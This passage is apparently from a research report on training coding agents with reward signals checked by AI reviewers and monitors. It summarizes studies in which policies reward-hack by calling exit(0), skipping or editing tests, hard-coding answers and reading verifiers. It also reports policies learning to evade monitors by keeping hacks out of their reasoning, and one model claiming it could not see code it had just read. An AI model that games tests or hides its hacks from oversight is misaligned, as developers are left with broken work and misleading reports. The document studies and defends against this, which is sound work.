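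These tricks would fail under a combined reward, because a refusal can't pass a test. But the study shows that a policy can find weaknesses shared by several judges, including some much larger than itself, and that these weaknesses can take a long time to appear. The policies' scores from the reference judge rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, as the policies apparently discovered what worked. The coding runs against Qwen3 235B lasted only 400 steps. Step counts aren't directly comparable across models and tasks, but a short trial without evasion is weak evidence that a longer one would also be free of it.

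### Changing how strongly a flag counts

In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues also tested how much influence the flag should have on the reward. They tried maximum penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points, against a reward of 3 points for passing. They also varied the threshold for a flag, and compared a fixed penalty with screening and with a penalty proportional to the suspicion score. To compare these designs on one scale, they divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps.

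The policy hacked less often in runs where penalties had more influence (correlation −0.65). Half-size penalties and insensitive thresholds failed to curb hacking. In those runs, the policy didn't need to evade the reviewer first, because hacking was worthwhile even if it was occasionally penalized.

In the probe runs, greater influence was associated with a larger shift in the policy's internal activity, although the correlation was only −0.24. The paper's abstract states the tradeoff more generally, saying that monitors which give the policy more learning signal prevent more hacking but are "more often evaded". The evidence that more influential judges are evaded more often is thin. Judges flagged too few attempts for their influence to vary much, so the researchers couldn't analyse it in the same way.

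Screening gives the policy less information about the reviewer than a penalty does. Screening with probes completely prevented the shift in internal activity, but policies still learned hacks whose text the probe misclassified. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

Even when the researchers used the true labels to screen out every hack, four of ten runs still learned to hack. An attempt was labeled a hack only if it overrode the tests and failed the real ones, so attempts that overrode the tests but also contained a correct solution stayed in. Those attempts earned full reward, and GRPO reinforced the whole answer, including the override. Overrides became more common until most of the policy's answers contained one, and many of those answers were wrong. A reviewer used for screening should therefore flag all test tampering, whether or not the attempt needed it to pass.

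### Runs that stopped producing useful code

Some policies avoided the reviewer by making no attempt at the problem. They wrote a short piece of valid code, or filled the answer with blank space or garbled text. This happened in 40% of the probe runs with a doubled proportional penalty.

The rewards make this outcome easy to understand. At double size, the penalty is 6 times the suspicion score. Suppose an honest attempt compiles but fails the tests, and the probe gives it a mild suspicion score of 0.25. A one-line answer that makes no attempt also compiles and gets a score of 0.03:

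failed honest attempt = 0.5 − 6 × 0.25 = −1.0

one-line answer = 0.5 − 6 × 0.03 = 0.32

If the other 15 attempts in the group are all failures like the first, the one-line answer has an advantage of about +3.9, the highest possible in a group of 16, so GRPO will strongly reinforce it. From the beginning, the average penalty at this size was close to the reward for a correct solution, so the reviewer's score affected training more than the tests did.

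A developer who saw only the reviewer's flags would think such a run had succeeded, because the flags disappear, but the test results show the failure immediately. Penalising only attempts that pass the tests would, in principle, remove this incentive too.

Degeneration was rare, with 12 cases in the study's 670 runs. Two of these were in runs with partial credit for the share of tests passed, and in both the answers grew until they hit the length limit. Partial credit otherwise made little difference to how often policies hacked.

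### Easier problems

Easier training problems reduced hacking with or without a reviewer. The standard problem set had a starting solve rate of 20%, and the researchers built two easier sets of the same size with rates of 38% and 49%. Without a reviewer, all runs on the standard set hacked, compared with 60% on the easiest set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Among runs that hacked, those on the easiest set solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems than those on the standard set.

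A higher solve rate raises the average reward for honest work, but this can't be the full explanation, because without a reviewer a successful hack earns 3.5 points and an honest attempt on the easiest set averages only about 2. GRPO probably accounts for some of the difference, since it gives a hack a smaller advantage when other attempts in the group also succeed.

Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps to test whether policies trained on easier problems needed more time to learn the hack. Neither the hacking rate nor performance changed significantly.

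### Combining the improvements

The researchers then tested their recommendations on two tasks outside coding. They replaced some hard examples with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and lowered the threshold so that the reviewer caught more hacks. For probes, they used screening instead of a penalty.

In the medical chat task, the policy could earn half the full reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The original judge caught only 14% of such answers before training, so its threshold could be improved a lot. With the changes, the judge reduced this behaviour by 23.2 percentage points compared with no reviewer, to the same level as training without the loophole, and without reducing performance. The improved probe reduced it by 22.4 points.

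In the other task, the policy wrote short biographies, and a reward that gave detail double weight led it to invent facts. The original judge didn't reduce this at all. The improved judge reduced it by 86.2 points, and both the lower threshold and the stronger model were essential. The improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. It detected 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking became established.

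In the conference abstract, Wong and colleagues say that the improved designs reduced hacking "from 70-100% to 0%", but in the full paper's abstract they say only that the designs reduced it "to before-training levels in some interventions". The more cautious wording fits the results better, because most of the hacking remained with the biography probe, and the medical model already agreed with some wrong suggestions before training. They add in the paper's discussion that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

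### How far the coding results apply

All of the coding results come from one policy with 4 billion parameters. A larger policy might find subtler ways around a judge, but it might also solve more problems legitimately and have less reward to gain from hacking. Because the policy wrote no chain of thought, the experiment can't show whether penalizing its answers would also lead it to hide its reasoning.

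The researchers knew the only loophole, so they could label every attempt, and they used labelled attempts to set the judges' thresholds. A developer facing an unknown hack could do neither. But the experiment was harder on the reviewer than a well-prepared training run would be, because the loophole stayed open throughout and could earn the full test reward on any problem. Running the tests out of the policy's reach would have closed it without a reviewer.

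The answers were also short, self-contained programs. A reviewer of repository changes may have to find a few suspicious lines in a long diff, and the policy has many more places to put them. The coding experiment doesn't test off-task changes, which would be much harder to label correctly by running code.

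## Whether the verdict should enter the reward at all

Wong and colleagues found that policies trained against a reviewer often kept hacking and made their hacks harder to recognise. Most of the disagreement about how to respond is among three positions. The first is to penalise whatever the reviewer flags and let the reviewer read anything that improves its judgement, including the policy's chain of thought. The second is to let the tests alone set the reward, while the developer uses the reviewer's flags to find and repair faulty tasks. The third, a compromise, is to penalise flagged diffs and actions but never show the reviewer the chain of thought, which a separate monitor can read without affecting the reward.

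If the verdict is used only for monitoring, a hack keeps earning reward until somebody repairs the task. Using the verdict as a penalty reduces the reward for known hacks, but it may also remove the evidence that would reveal new ones.

### When hacks keep their reward

OpenAI used a monitor only for observation while training a frontier reasoning model on coding tasks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the attempts during training. The reasoning model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every task. One called `exit(0)` to end the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing framework skip a test. Both spread quickly, then almost disappeared once the team fixed the bugs that allowed them. The team noticed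 the first hack at about the same time as the monitor flagged it, but the monitor found the second before any person did.

The monitor also found hacks that worked on only a few tasks. In some attempts, the policy decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution. In others, it wrote its own version of a whole library, such as pandas, to replace the functions that checked its work. Developers can write a rule to block each of these hacks once they know about it, so a monitor can reduce hacking even if its verdict never enters the reward.

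The weakness of this approach is that training reinforces each hack until the repair is ready, and keeps reinforcing any hack the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that repairing only what the monitor finds could gradually favour hacks it can't find, although they had seen no sign of this. Monitoring also does little about off-task changes. When a policy rewrites `retry.py` during an unrelated task, the scoring script has no bug to fix, and training will keep rewarding the edit unless the reward includes a penalty for it.

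Rewarded hacks may also affect how a model behaves outside coding. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to hack the company's production coding tasks. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, those models went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. This spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. Golechha and colleagues also report some of the effect in training that didn't use a company's production tasks. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, by Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), cites the Anthropic study as evidence that reward hacking could lead to deception and sabotage of research.

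In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that suggests narrower damage. Its researchers trained a version of Claude on the most hackable environments they could find, and the model learned to cheat habitually on benchmarks. On requests unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused, for instance, to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to help with such requests by telling it that its work would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

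Even the narrower damage matters for a coding agent, because an operator's repository, with its test suite, can look a lot like a graded task. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it adapts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards, and reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. This is a problem for both sides of the argument, because such a model has reason to satisfy whatever sets the reward, whether tests alone or tests and a reviewer, rather than the operator.

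### What the reasoning reveals, and what a penalty does to it

The warning against penalising comes mainly from Baker and colleagues, who measured how much reading the chain of thought helps a monitor. They gave the monitor, GPT-4o, either the agent's actions and final output or the whole trajectory, including its reasoning. A text search could identify the two widespread hacks afterwards, so the researchers had a reliable standard to check the monitor against.

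| What the monitor read | Recall, `exit(0)` | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, output and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

When the monitor could read the reasoning, the share of hacks it missed fell from 40% to 5%. The precision figures are probably too low, because a flag on any other real hack counted as a mistake. The gain in recall may be smaller for a monitor that is better at reading code, since this one missed calls to `exit(0)` 60% of the time even though they are visible in the code.

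The researchers then tested what happens when the monitor's verdict enters the reward. They trained a less advanced model on the same kind of task. It could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed with the model's edits to the tests but failed once the researchers reversed them. The monitor in this experiment read only the chain of thought. In the baseline run, where tests alone set the reward, the model cheated more and more, but the cheating was explicit in its chain of thought, and by the middle of training the monitor caught almost every case.

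In the other run, the verdict was a gate: an attempt earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor didn't flag it. The resulting policy produced more honest solutions than the baseline and cheated less often. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell to almost zero. In a typical attempt late in training, the policy reasoned about sensible ways to fix the code and which files to check, then changed a test so that it would pass.

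An invented example shows why Baker and colleagues consider this worse, even though total cheating fell. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attempts are hacks and an unpenalised monitor catches 95 of them, so five go unnoticed. If a penalty cuts hacks to 40 but also cuts the monitor's recall to 5%, the monitor catches two and misses 38. The developer then has more than seven times as many unnoticed hacks and would probably conclude that the problem was solved. The unpenalised policy is better only if the developer acts on the 95 flags, such as by repairing the tasks or discarding the work.

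Baker and colleagues tested discarding flagged answers with two policies, one trained with a penalty for flagged answers and one without. They let each policy try a task up to 32 times and accepted the first answer that the monitor didn't flag. Early in training, the penalised policy produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised one and cheated no more often. From about a quarter of the way through, the number of hacks among its accepted answers grew rapidly, while the rate for the unpenalised policy stayed low. By the middle of training, however, the monitor often flagged all 32 of the unpenalised policy's answers, so a developer who relied on this filter instead of a penalty would get safer answers but fewer of them.

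The result is weaker evidence against a reviewer of code changes than it may appear. The policy cheated by editing tests. Any reviewer that reads the diff could see those edits, and a scoring script can undo them without a model. Baker and colleagues note that such simple hacks worked only because the monitor never looked at the actions. They also expect more complex hacks to be harder to carry out without reasoning about them openly. The experiment therefore shows how a policy's reasoning changes when that reasoning is penalized, but not how well a reward combining test results with review of diffs would work. Baker and colleagues advise keeping the chain of thought free of strong training pressure, even if this lowers performance somewhat.

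OpenAI evidently doesn't want its graders to see the chain of thought. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list accidental grading of the chain of thought among the current threats to monitoring, and cite OpenAI's May 2026 report on the subject. The same accident could happen with a model that reviews code changes, because a trajectory log contains reasoning alongside commands and outputs. A developer who wants to hide the reasoning from the reviewer has to remove it with code and check that none is left.

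### Penalties on the output alone

Hiding the chain of thought from the reviewer may not stop the reward from distorting it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note from July 2025, reports that penalising something in a model's output can also remove it from the model's reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on small puzzles. In one, the model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector, and it lost reward each time its answer used the word "detector". The word also became rarer in the reasoning, which was not penalised, and in some runs it disappeared from the reasoning entirely.

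In another experiment, closer to coding, the model had to submit the answer to a grid puzzle to a script called `verifier.py`, which contained the expected answer in a variable named `GROUND_TRUTH`. The researchers had altered that answer so that an honest solution would fail, and the model could pass only by reading or changing the script. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning too, but the model kept reading the variable as before.

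The researchers then replaced the banned phrase with a language-model judge. The judge received the model's explanation of each command but not the command itself, and lowered the reward if the explanation mentioned reading the verifier. Such mentions became less common in both the explanations and the reasoning. In many attempts, the model read the verifier's code and wrote in the same turn that it couldn't see that code.

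The note proposes two explanations. First, the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the output, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. Second, the output depends on the reasoning before it. If reasoning that avoids a topic tends to lead to output that avoids it, rewarding that output also reinforces the reasoning.

In a reply under the post, one of the researchers suggested a way to remove the second effect. Let T be the reward for completing the task and P the penalty, written as a negative number. Let g₁ be the change to the model that would make the reasoning text more likely, and g₂ the change that would make the output more likely. In the simple training method they used, the update is:

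update = (T + P) × g₁ + (T + P) × g₂

The proposal leaves the penalty out of the part that concerns the reasoning:

update = T × g₁ + (T + P) × g₂

For a flagged hack that passes the tests, with T = 1 and P = −2, the ordinary update makes both the reasoning and the output less likely, each with a weight of −1. The altered update still makes the output less likely but gives the reasoning a weight of +1. This keeps candid reasoning from losing reward, but it also reinforces the reasoning that planned the hack, which could bring the hack back. The note reports no test of this proposal. It does report a test of separate models for the reasoning and the output, which sometimes kept the penalised word in the reasoning but gave very uneven results.

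Commenters on the post objected that the hack needed little or no reasoning, so the model lost nothing by leaving the reasoning out. They also objected that each experiment used a single task, and that in the verifier task cheating was the only way to earn the task reward. They added that the judge penalised talk about the hack while the command that carried it out was hidden, which is close to rewarding concealment. One commenter expected the effect to be weaker in larger models that distinguish more clearly between reasoning and answer. Another noted that the pass rate was lower with the judge's penalty (82.6%) than without it (93.8%), and asked how hard the researchers had searched for the result. The researchers replied that the banned phrases were the first they had tried, though the judge's prompt took several attempts. In a run four times as long, mentions of the hack in the reasoning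 fell further and the pass rate recovered to 87%.

The objection about the hidden command matters most for code review. A reviewer that reads the diff penalises the lookup table itself, so the policy can avoid the penalty by not writing lookup tables. If the reviewer reads comments and closing summaries too, it also penalises admissions, which is much closer to what the judge in the research note did. Another benefit of stripping that text from the reviewer's input is that the policy loses less reward for being open about a hack. Some pressure to disguise hacks remains whenever the reviewer catches plain hacks more often than disguised ones, since reasoning that leads to a disguised hack then earns more reward.

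Follow-up experiments in 2026 tested whether concealment spreads to tasks outside the training data. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked hints, such as which answer the grader would score highest. They instructed the models to ignore the hints but gave higher rewards for using them. A second model penalised any mention of using the hints, either in the reasoning or only in a summary written afterwards. After training on three sets of questions, the trained models answered a fourth kind, along with medical questions in which a user held a dangerous false belief. They still followed the hints and seldom revealed this in their reasoning, even when the penalty had applied only to the summary.

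If this holds for larger models, a penalty on one kind of coding task could make reasoning less informative on many others, but the evidence isn't yet strong enough to assume it does. The published graphs show the clearest of four runs, and using a hint requires no reasoning. When the researchers wrote the hints in ordinary prose instead of a marked block, the concealment learned under a penalty on the reasoning carried over to only two of the four held-out question sets.

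### When nobody penalises the reasoning

The case for monitoring alone assumes that reasoning stays informative if the developer keeps it out of the reward. Yan and Hewitt tested this by training pairs of models from the same starting point, one with a reward that matched the task and the other with a faulty reward. In the coding task, the correct reward required a solution to pass all ten tests, while the faulty one required it to pass at least one and fail at least one. In the second task, the faulty reward favoured answers that exceeded a stated word limit. In the third, it favoured ratings that preferred text from one company's model over equally good text from another's.

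The models trained on the faulty rewards learned the unwanted behaviour in at least 59% of coding answers and at least 93% of the others. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these hacks on average, even though no reviewer had penalised anything. On the word-limit task, models reasoned about keeping within the limit and then wrote up to three times the allowed length. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

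This looks very different from the openness that Baker and colleagues saw in their unpenalised policy, and the type of hack may explain why. To edit a test file, an agent has to choose a file and plan a change, and that plan tends to appear in the reasoning. Writing too much, or writing slightly wrong code, can become a habit that needs no plan. Consistent with this explanation, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that training hadn't made the reasoning of two frontier models materially less informative, but that reasoning became shorter and less informative on some tasks the models could do with less reasoning. For coding agents, this suggests that a monitor that reads the reasoning will be better at catching searches for a leaked fix than narrow branches that happen to match the tests.

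The 18% figure shouldn't be taken as a code reviewer's recall, because the monitor didn't see the answers and the faulty coding reward was an extreme case. It punished correct solutions, which a weak test suite normally accepts.

Yan and Hewitt also offer a remedy that needs no prior knowledge of the hack. After a first training run, they showed a language model some attempts with their rewards and asked it to describe what was being rewarded. They tried eight descriptions and kept the one that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt. In a second run, they added this description to the prompt for half of the attempts at each task, but updated the model as if all attempts had been written without it. This taught the model to state in its reasoning what was actually being rewarded, and the share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%.

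Hacking fell only from 87% to 79% of answers, and on the rating task the monitor wrongly flagged more of the correctly trained models' work. The description may be more useful to a developer than the second run. For the coding task, it said that the reward favoured solutions that would fail at least one valid test, so a developer would know what to repair.

### Learning the hack in parameters that can be removed

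Ward and colleagues propose using the flag to determine which parts of the model learn from an attempt, an idea known as gradient routing. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), never changes the reward.

The method adds two small groups of neurons, called adapters, to every layer of a model whose original parameters stay fixed. The developer will keep one adapter and delete the other. Training then repeats these steps:

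1. The policy attempts the tasks with both adapters switched on, and the scoring script rewards the attempts as usual.
2. A monitor flags the attempts in which it detects a hack.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the removable adapter, with double weight.
4. The policy also practises on a separate set of tasks, the anchor environment, with only the kept adapter switched on. These tasks should offer no opportunity to hack.

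The double weight makes up for the adapter that a flagged attempt doesn't update. Without the double weight, training would push the policy less strongly towards flagged behaviour, so the flag would act as an indirect penalty. After training, the developer deletes the removable adapter, which also removes the hack if the method has worked.

Ward and colleagues adjust GRPO's formula so that flagged attempts don't affect the average against which it compares the others:

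advantage = (reward − mean reward of unflagged attempts) / standard deviation of all rewards

Four of the five attempts at the duration parser pass the tests. If the monitor flags the lookup table, the edited test and the retry edit, the unflagged attempts are the honest parser and the failure, with a mean reward of 0.5. The standard deviation of all five rewards is 0.4, so the honest parser has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.4 = +1.25 and the failure has −1.25. Both adapters are trained on these two attempts. The three flagged attempts also have an advantage of +1.25, but only the removable adapter is trained on them. A gate would have given them a negative advantage and trained the policy to avoid whatever the monitor could detect.

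The main test used Countdown-Code, an environment based on an arithmetic game. The model receives a few numbers, such as 44, 19 and 35, and a target, such as 98, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It returns one file with the solution and one with the test, and earns the full reward if its solution passes its own version of the test. It can therefore cheat by making the test accept anything, by removing the check that each number appears once, or by changing the numbers to make an easier problem. The monitor detected only tests that accept anything.

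After preparatory training that included hacks, Qwen3-8B cheated in 4.7% of attempts at the start. With no intervention, it learned to make the test accept anything in most attempts. With a penalty for flagged attempts, it completely stopped doing this and learned to remove the number check instead.

| Model | Share of attempts that hack |
|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7% |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | about 26%, by removing the number check |
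| Two adapters that both learn from every attempt, one then deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, after deleting the removable adapter | 1.6% |

A developer who relied on this monitor would see no hacks from the penalised policy. The third row shows that the benefit comes from controlling what each adapter learns, not from deleting an adapter alone. GRAFT also improved honest performance. On a version of the game that doesn't allow cheating, the model solved 79.2% of problems, up from 60.2%, although the paper's text gives the gain as roughly 16 percentage points.

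The result probably occurred because, with the removable adapter switched on, the policy already earned the full reward by replacing the test, so it had nothing to gain from discovering another hack. A penalty takes that reward away, so the policy can gain by finding another hack. Ward and colleagues suggest two further mechanisms, both of which would reduce what the kept adapter learns from a missed hack, but they consider their evidence for these limited.

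They also used LeetCode problems with a visible test to check whether cheating carried over to other coding tasks. The table shows the share of answers that hard-coded the expected results, which is the same fault as special-casing.

| Model trained on Countdown-Code | Hard-coded answers on LeetCode problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 8.8% |
| No intervention | 31.2% |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | 28.8% |
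| GRAFT, before deletion | 30.8% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 7.6% |

Hard-coding was impossible in Countdown-Code, so the removable adapter had apparently learned something more general than one trick. The penalised policy was about as likely to special-case as the one trained with no intervention, although its figure is uncertain because it averages only three widely varying runs. The last row also needs caution because GRAFT's anchor environment consisted of LeetCode problems without the loophole, and training on those alone gave a rate of 7.2%.

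### Where gradient routing fails

GRAFT still depends on the monitor finding a useful sample of hacks. A missed hack updates both adapters, so the adapter that is kept can learn the hack if enough are missed. In a test with a much smaller model, the policy answered addition problems and earned extra reward for filler words such as "indeed" and "actually". GRAFT suppressed the filler words when the monitor could detect one set of them, but when Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable sets, the finished model used filler words about 60% of the time.

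The method also fails when the policy hacks on every attempt. In one sorting task, the policy came to copy the unsorted list on every prompt, so the kept adapter had no examples of sorting to learn from. A penalty did slightly better there because it gave the policy an incentive to try sorting. GRAFT often solved fewer tasks than a penalty in other settings too, possibly because some useful skills ended up in the adapter that the researchers deleted.

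The evidence doesn't yet cover a reviewer that is a language model. The monitors followed fixed rules with simple blind spots. The researchers chose environments where penalties were known to fail and didn't estimate how often they fail in practice. The reinforcement learning experiments used single answers and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The only experiment with longer coding trajectories trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded attempts, half of them hacks, with a fifth of the hacks flagged. When prompted to cheat, the trained model cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for the untrained model. Without that prompt, cheating stayed below about 5% with most methods, so GRAFT had little room to do better, and each method had only one run.

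GRAFT would probably handle off-task changes poorly because it assigns whole attempts to an adapter. If the reviewer flagged the retry edit, both that edit and the legitimate parser in the same diff would go to the removable adapter. A false positive also removes a good example from the kept adapter's training but, as with screening, doesn't train it to avoid legitimate work. Ward and colleagues note that a developer with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for routing. The developer might sensibly penalise faults that are easy to verify, such as tampering, and route those on which the reviewer's errors follow a pattern.

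Inoculation prompting pursues the same goal without a reviewer in the training loop. The developer adds an instruction during training that allows or requests the hack, then removes it before release. One such prompt, which Ward and colleagues took from MacDiarmid and colleagues, includes the words "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". The idea is that a model told to hack during training is less likely to learn to hack unprompted. In Countdown-Code, the best of several prompts reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT. When only half of the tasks allowed cheating, the two methods did equally well. Inoculation prompting needs few extra resources, but it conflicts with the advice to tell a policy which shortcuts are forbidden. That advice makes sense when most violations lose their reward. If violations keep their reward,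 a prohibition may teach the policy that it can ignore instructions, and permission may be safer.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

No experiment has compared these positions on the same policy, tasks and reviewer. Baker and colleagues penalised the reasoning without looking at the code, Wong and colleagues penalised answers from a model that wrote no reasoning, and Ward and colleagues didn't use a language model as the monitor. A direct comparison would train one reasoning model on repository tasks with two planted loopholes, one that the reviewer usually catches and one that it usually misses. Ordinary code would need to detect both. Each run would use the reviewer's flags in one of four ways: only for repairs, as a penalty based on the diff, as a penalty based on the diff and the reasoning, or for gradient routing.

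The most informative measurement would be the recall of a second monitor that reads the reasoning and never affects the reward. If a penalty based on the diff reduced both hacks and left this monitor's recall unchanged, there would be little reason to drop the penalty, and hiding the reasoning from the reviewer would be enough. If the harder-to-detect hack became more common while the second monitor's recall fell, the penalty would be concealing the problem, and routing or watching would be better.

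The case for watching also depends on how quickly a team can repair its tasks and what the policy learns in the meantime. Developers could measure this by stopping a run at several points after a hack appears, then testing each checkpoint on unrelated work, with and without signs that someone is grading it. If a few days of rewarded hacking doesn't change behavior outside the affected tasks, watching does little harm. If the habit persists after the repair, the case for early penalties is stronger, even with an imperfect reviewer.

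The effect of scale is also unknown. The experiments on output penalties used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and hacks that required almost no planning. Repeating them with a frontier model and hacks that take many steps would show whether a policy can leave its plan out of its reasoning and still carry it out.

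## Checking the reviewer during training and accepting the result

Before training, the developer measures the reviewer's recall and false-positive rate on the starting policy's attempts. Both can change as the policy learns, so the developer has to keep measuring them during the run, whether the reviewer's verdict changes the reward or is only used to find tasks to repair. At the end, the developer needs separate checks to decide whether to keep the trained model.

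### What to record

One of the most useful measurements comes from tests that have no effect on the reward. Hidden tests in the scoring script don't qualify, because a policy can slowly adapt to anything that sets its reward. The developer can set aside another group of tests for each task, called reserved tests here, and run them on a sample of attempts. Every 20 steps or so, the developer records:

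- the share of attempts that pass the scoring tests
- the share of passing attempts that the reviewer flags
- the share of passing attempts that also pass the reserved tests
- the length of attempts, and how much of each is prose or comments
- the share of reviews that end without a usable verdict

*Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the arithmetic environment that Ward and colleagues used, explains that hacks should be measured as a share of passing attempts, because a model that fails every test would otherwise seem never to hack. The choice also affects comparisons within a run. If one in ten passing attempts is a hack throughout and the pass rate rises from 30% to 60%, hacks double from 3% to 6% of all attempts, even though passing attempts are no more likely to be hacks.

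Attempted hacks that fail or that the scoring script undoes should be counted separately. *FrogNano* tracked these over five rounds of training. Simple rules flagged 21.3% of trajectories, more than eight times the 2.5% that a majority vote of three language models confirmed as attempted hacks. The confirmed rate stayed at or below 3% while the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.1% to 61.5%.

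Prose and code comments also need separate measurements. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, prose made up 10% of a typical hack in runs without a reviewer and 22% in runs with the judge's penalty. Comments fell from 33% of the code to 26%, even though the judge was more likely to miss hacks with many comments.

Missing verdicts can make a fault in the reviewer look like an improvement in the policy. If a training system treats an unreadable verdict as "no flag", a rise in unreadable verdicts lowers the flag rate. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed the same 90 changes to Django at three effort settings, for a total of 810 reviews. Fifteen reviews returned a verdict that the program couldn't read. At low effort, Opus 5.5 also skipped its reasoning in 18 of 90 reviews and approved the change in all 18.

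No single measurement identifies the cause of a change. The table lists some combinations that should prompt a closer look.

| Pattern | Possible problem | Innocent reading | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags fall, reserved-test passes stay flat | The policy disguises its hacks | It dropped harmless habits that the reviewer had wrongly flagged | Read unflagged passes |
| Scoring-test passes rise, reserved-test passes stay flat | Special-casing or a new hack | The reserved tests are too strict | Run them on the correct fix and read the failures |
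| Explanations grow, flags fall | The policy persuades the reviewer | It explains honest work more fully | Review the same attempts with the prose removed |
| Flags rise suddenly | A hack is spreading | The tasks or the reviewer changed | Run the old reviewer on the new attempts |
| Flags and scoring-test passes both fall | The policy has stopped trying | It gave up hacks and can't yet solve those tasks | Look for empty or trivial diffs |

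To see why the first pattern is suspicious, suppose the share of passing attempts with a flag falls from 10% to 2%, and the flagged attempts were all hacks that failed the reserved tests. If honest solutions had replaced them, the share of passing attempts that also pass the reserved tests would have risen by about eight percentage points. If that share instead stays at 75%, other attempts that fail those tests have probably replaced the hacks.

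Longer attempts are a weaker sign. *FrogNano*'s reasoning grew longer from round to round even though its reward came only from tests, and its developers added a length penalty to control the cost. Reserved tests can also mislead in both directions, as the held-out tests did for Gabor and colleagues.

### Updating the reviewer as the policy changes

The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward function stays effective as a policy improves. Its behaviour monitor therefore changes during training, through a loop with five steps:

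1. Train the policy for an interval with the current set of patterns.
2. Sample trajectories from the current policy, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
3. Have a language-model agent inspect them for new shortcuts.
4. Add the shortcuts that recur to the pattern set.
5. Use the updated monitor in the next interval, then repeat.

The priorities in step 2 make sense because training reinforces passing attempts, and flagged attempts can reveal variations on a known hack. The team compared training with and without the monitor but did not compare an updated pattern set with a fixed one, so how much the loop itself contributes is unknown.

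A monitor updated in this way always trails the policy. A pattern can cover a hack only after the hack has earned reward and turned up in the sample more than once, and the agent has noticed it. If a new hack makes up 1% of the passing attempts and the agent reads 100 of them at random, it has only a 26% chance of seeing at least two examples. At 5%, the chance is 96%, but by then the hack has spread. Since blocking one pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps in Lyu and colleagues' runs, an interval of 100 steps could leave a new hack unpenalised for a long time. A developer who finds a hack late may do better to return to a checkpoint from before it spread.

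Updating the monitor also makes its flag rate hard to compare over time. If the monitor flags 5% of passes in one interval and 8% in the next, after an update, the developer can't tell whether hacking increased or the new patterns catch more of it. Saving a random sample of attempts from every interval solves this, because the updated monitor can score the old attempts too. If it flags 9% of the earlier sample, the behaviour it detects has become slightly less common.

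The new version may also fit only the examples that prompted it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers tuned its prompt on 15 directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt agreed only 51.9% of the time. False positives can also accumulate as the pattern set grows. If each of 30 patterns wrongly flags a different 0.2% of honest attempts, together they flag 6%. Before using an update, the developer should test it on labelled attempts that nobody consulted while writing it, including plenty of honest ones. The training system should also apply the same version to every attempt in a GRPO group, or some advantages will reflect which version of the monitor was used rather than the quality of the work.

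### Auditing what the reviewer didn't flag

A low flag rate can mean that the policy rarely hacks or that the reviewer rarely detects hacks. To tell which, people have to read attempts that the reviewer did not flag. In a hypothetical audit, 10,000 attempts passed the tests and the reviewer flagged 200. People checked all 200 and a random 400 of the other 9,800.

| Group | Attempts | Checked | Hacks found | Estimated hacks in the group |
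|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 400 | 8 | 196 |

The 8 hacks are 2% of the 400 unflagged attempts that people checked, and 2% of 9,800 is 196. The estimated recall is:

120 / (120 + 196) = 38%

The reviewer therefore missed more hacks than it caught, although it flagged only 2% of attempts and 60% of its flags were right. Someone who looked only at the flagged attempts would have had no reason to suspect this.

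The estimate is rough because it depends on eight hacks. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the hack rate among unflagged attempts is about 1.0% to 3.9%, which corresponds to between 100 and 382 missed hacks and a recall between 24% and 55%. The audit still rules out a recall near 90%.

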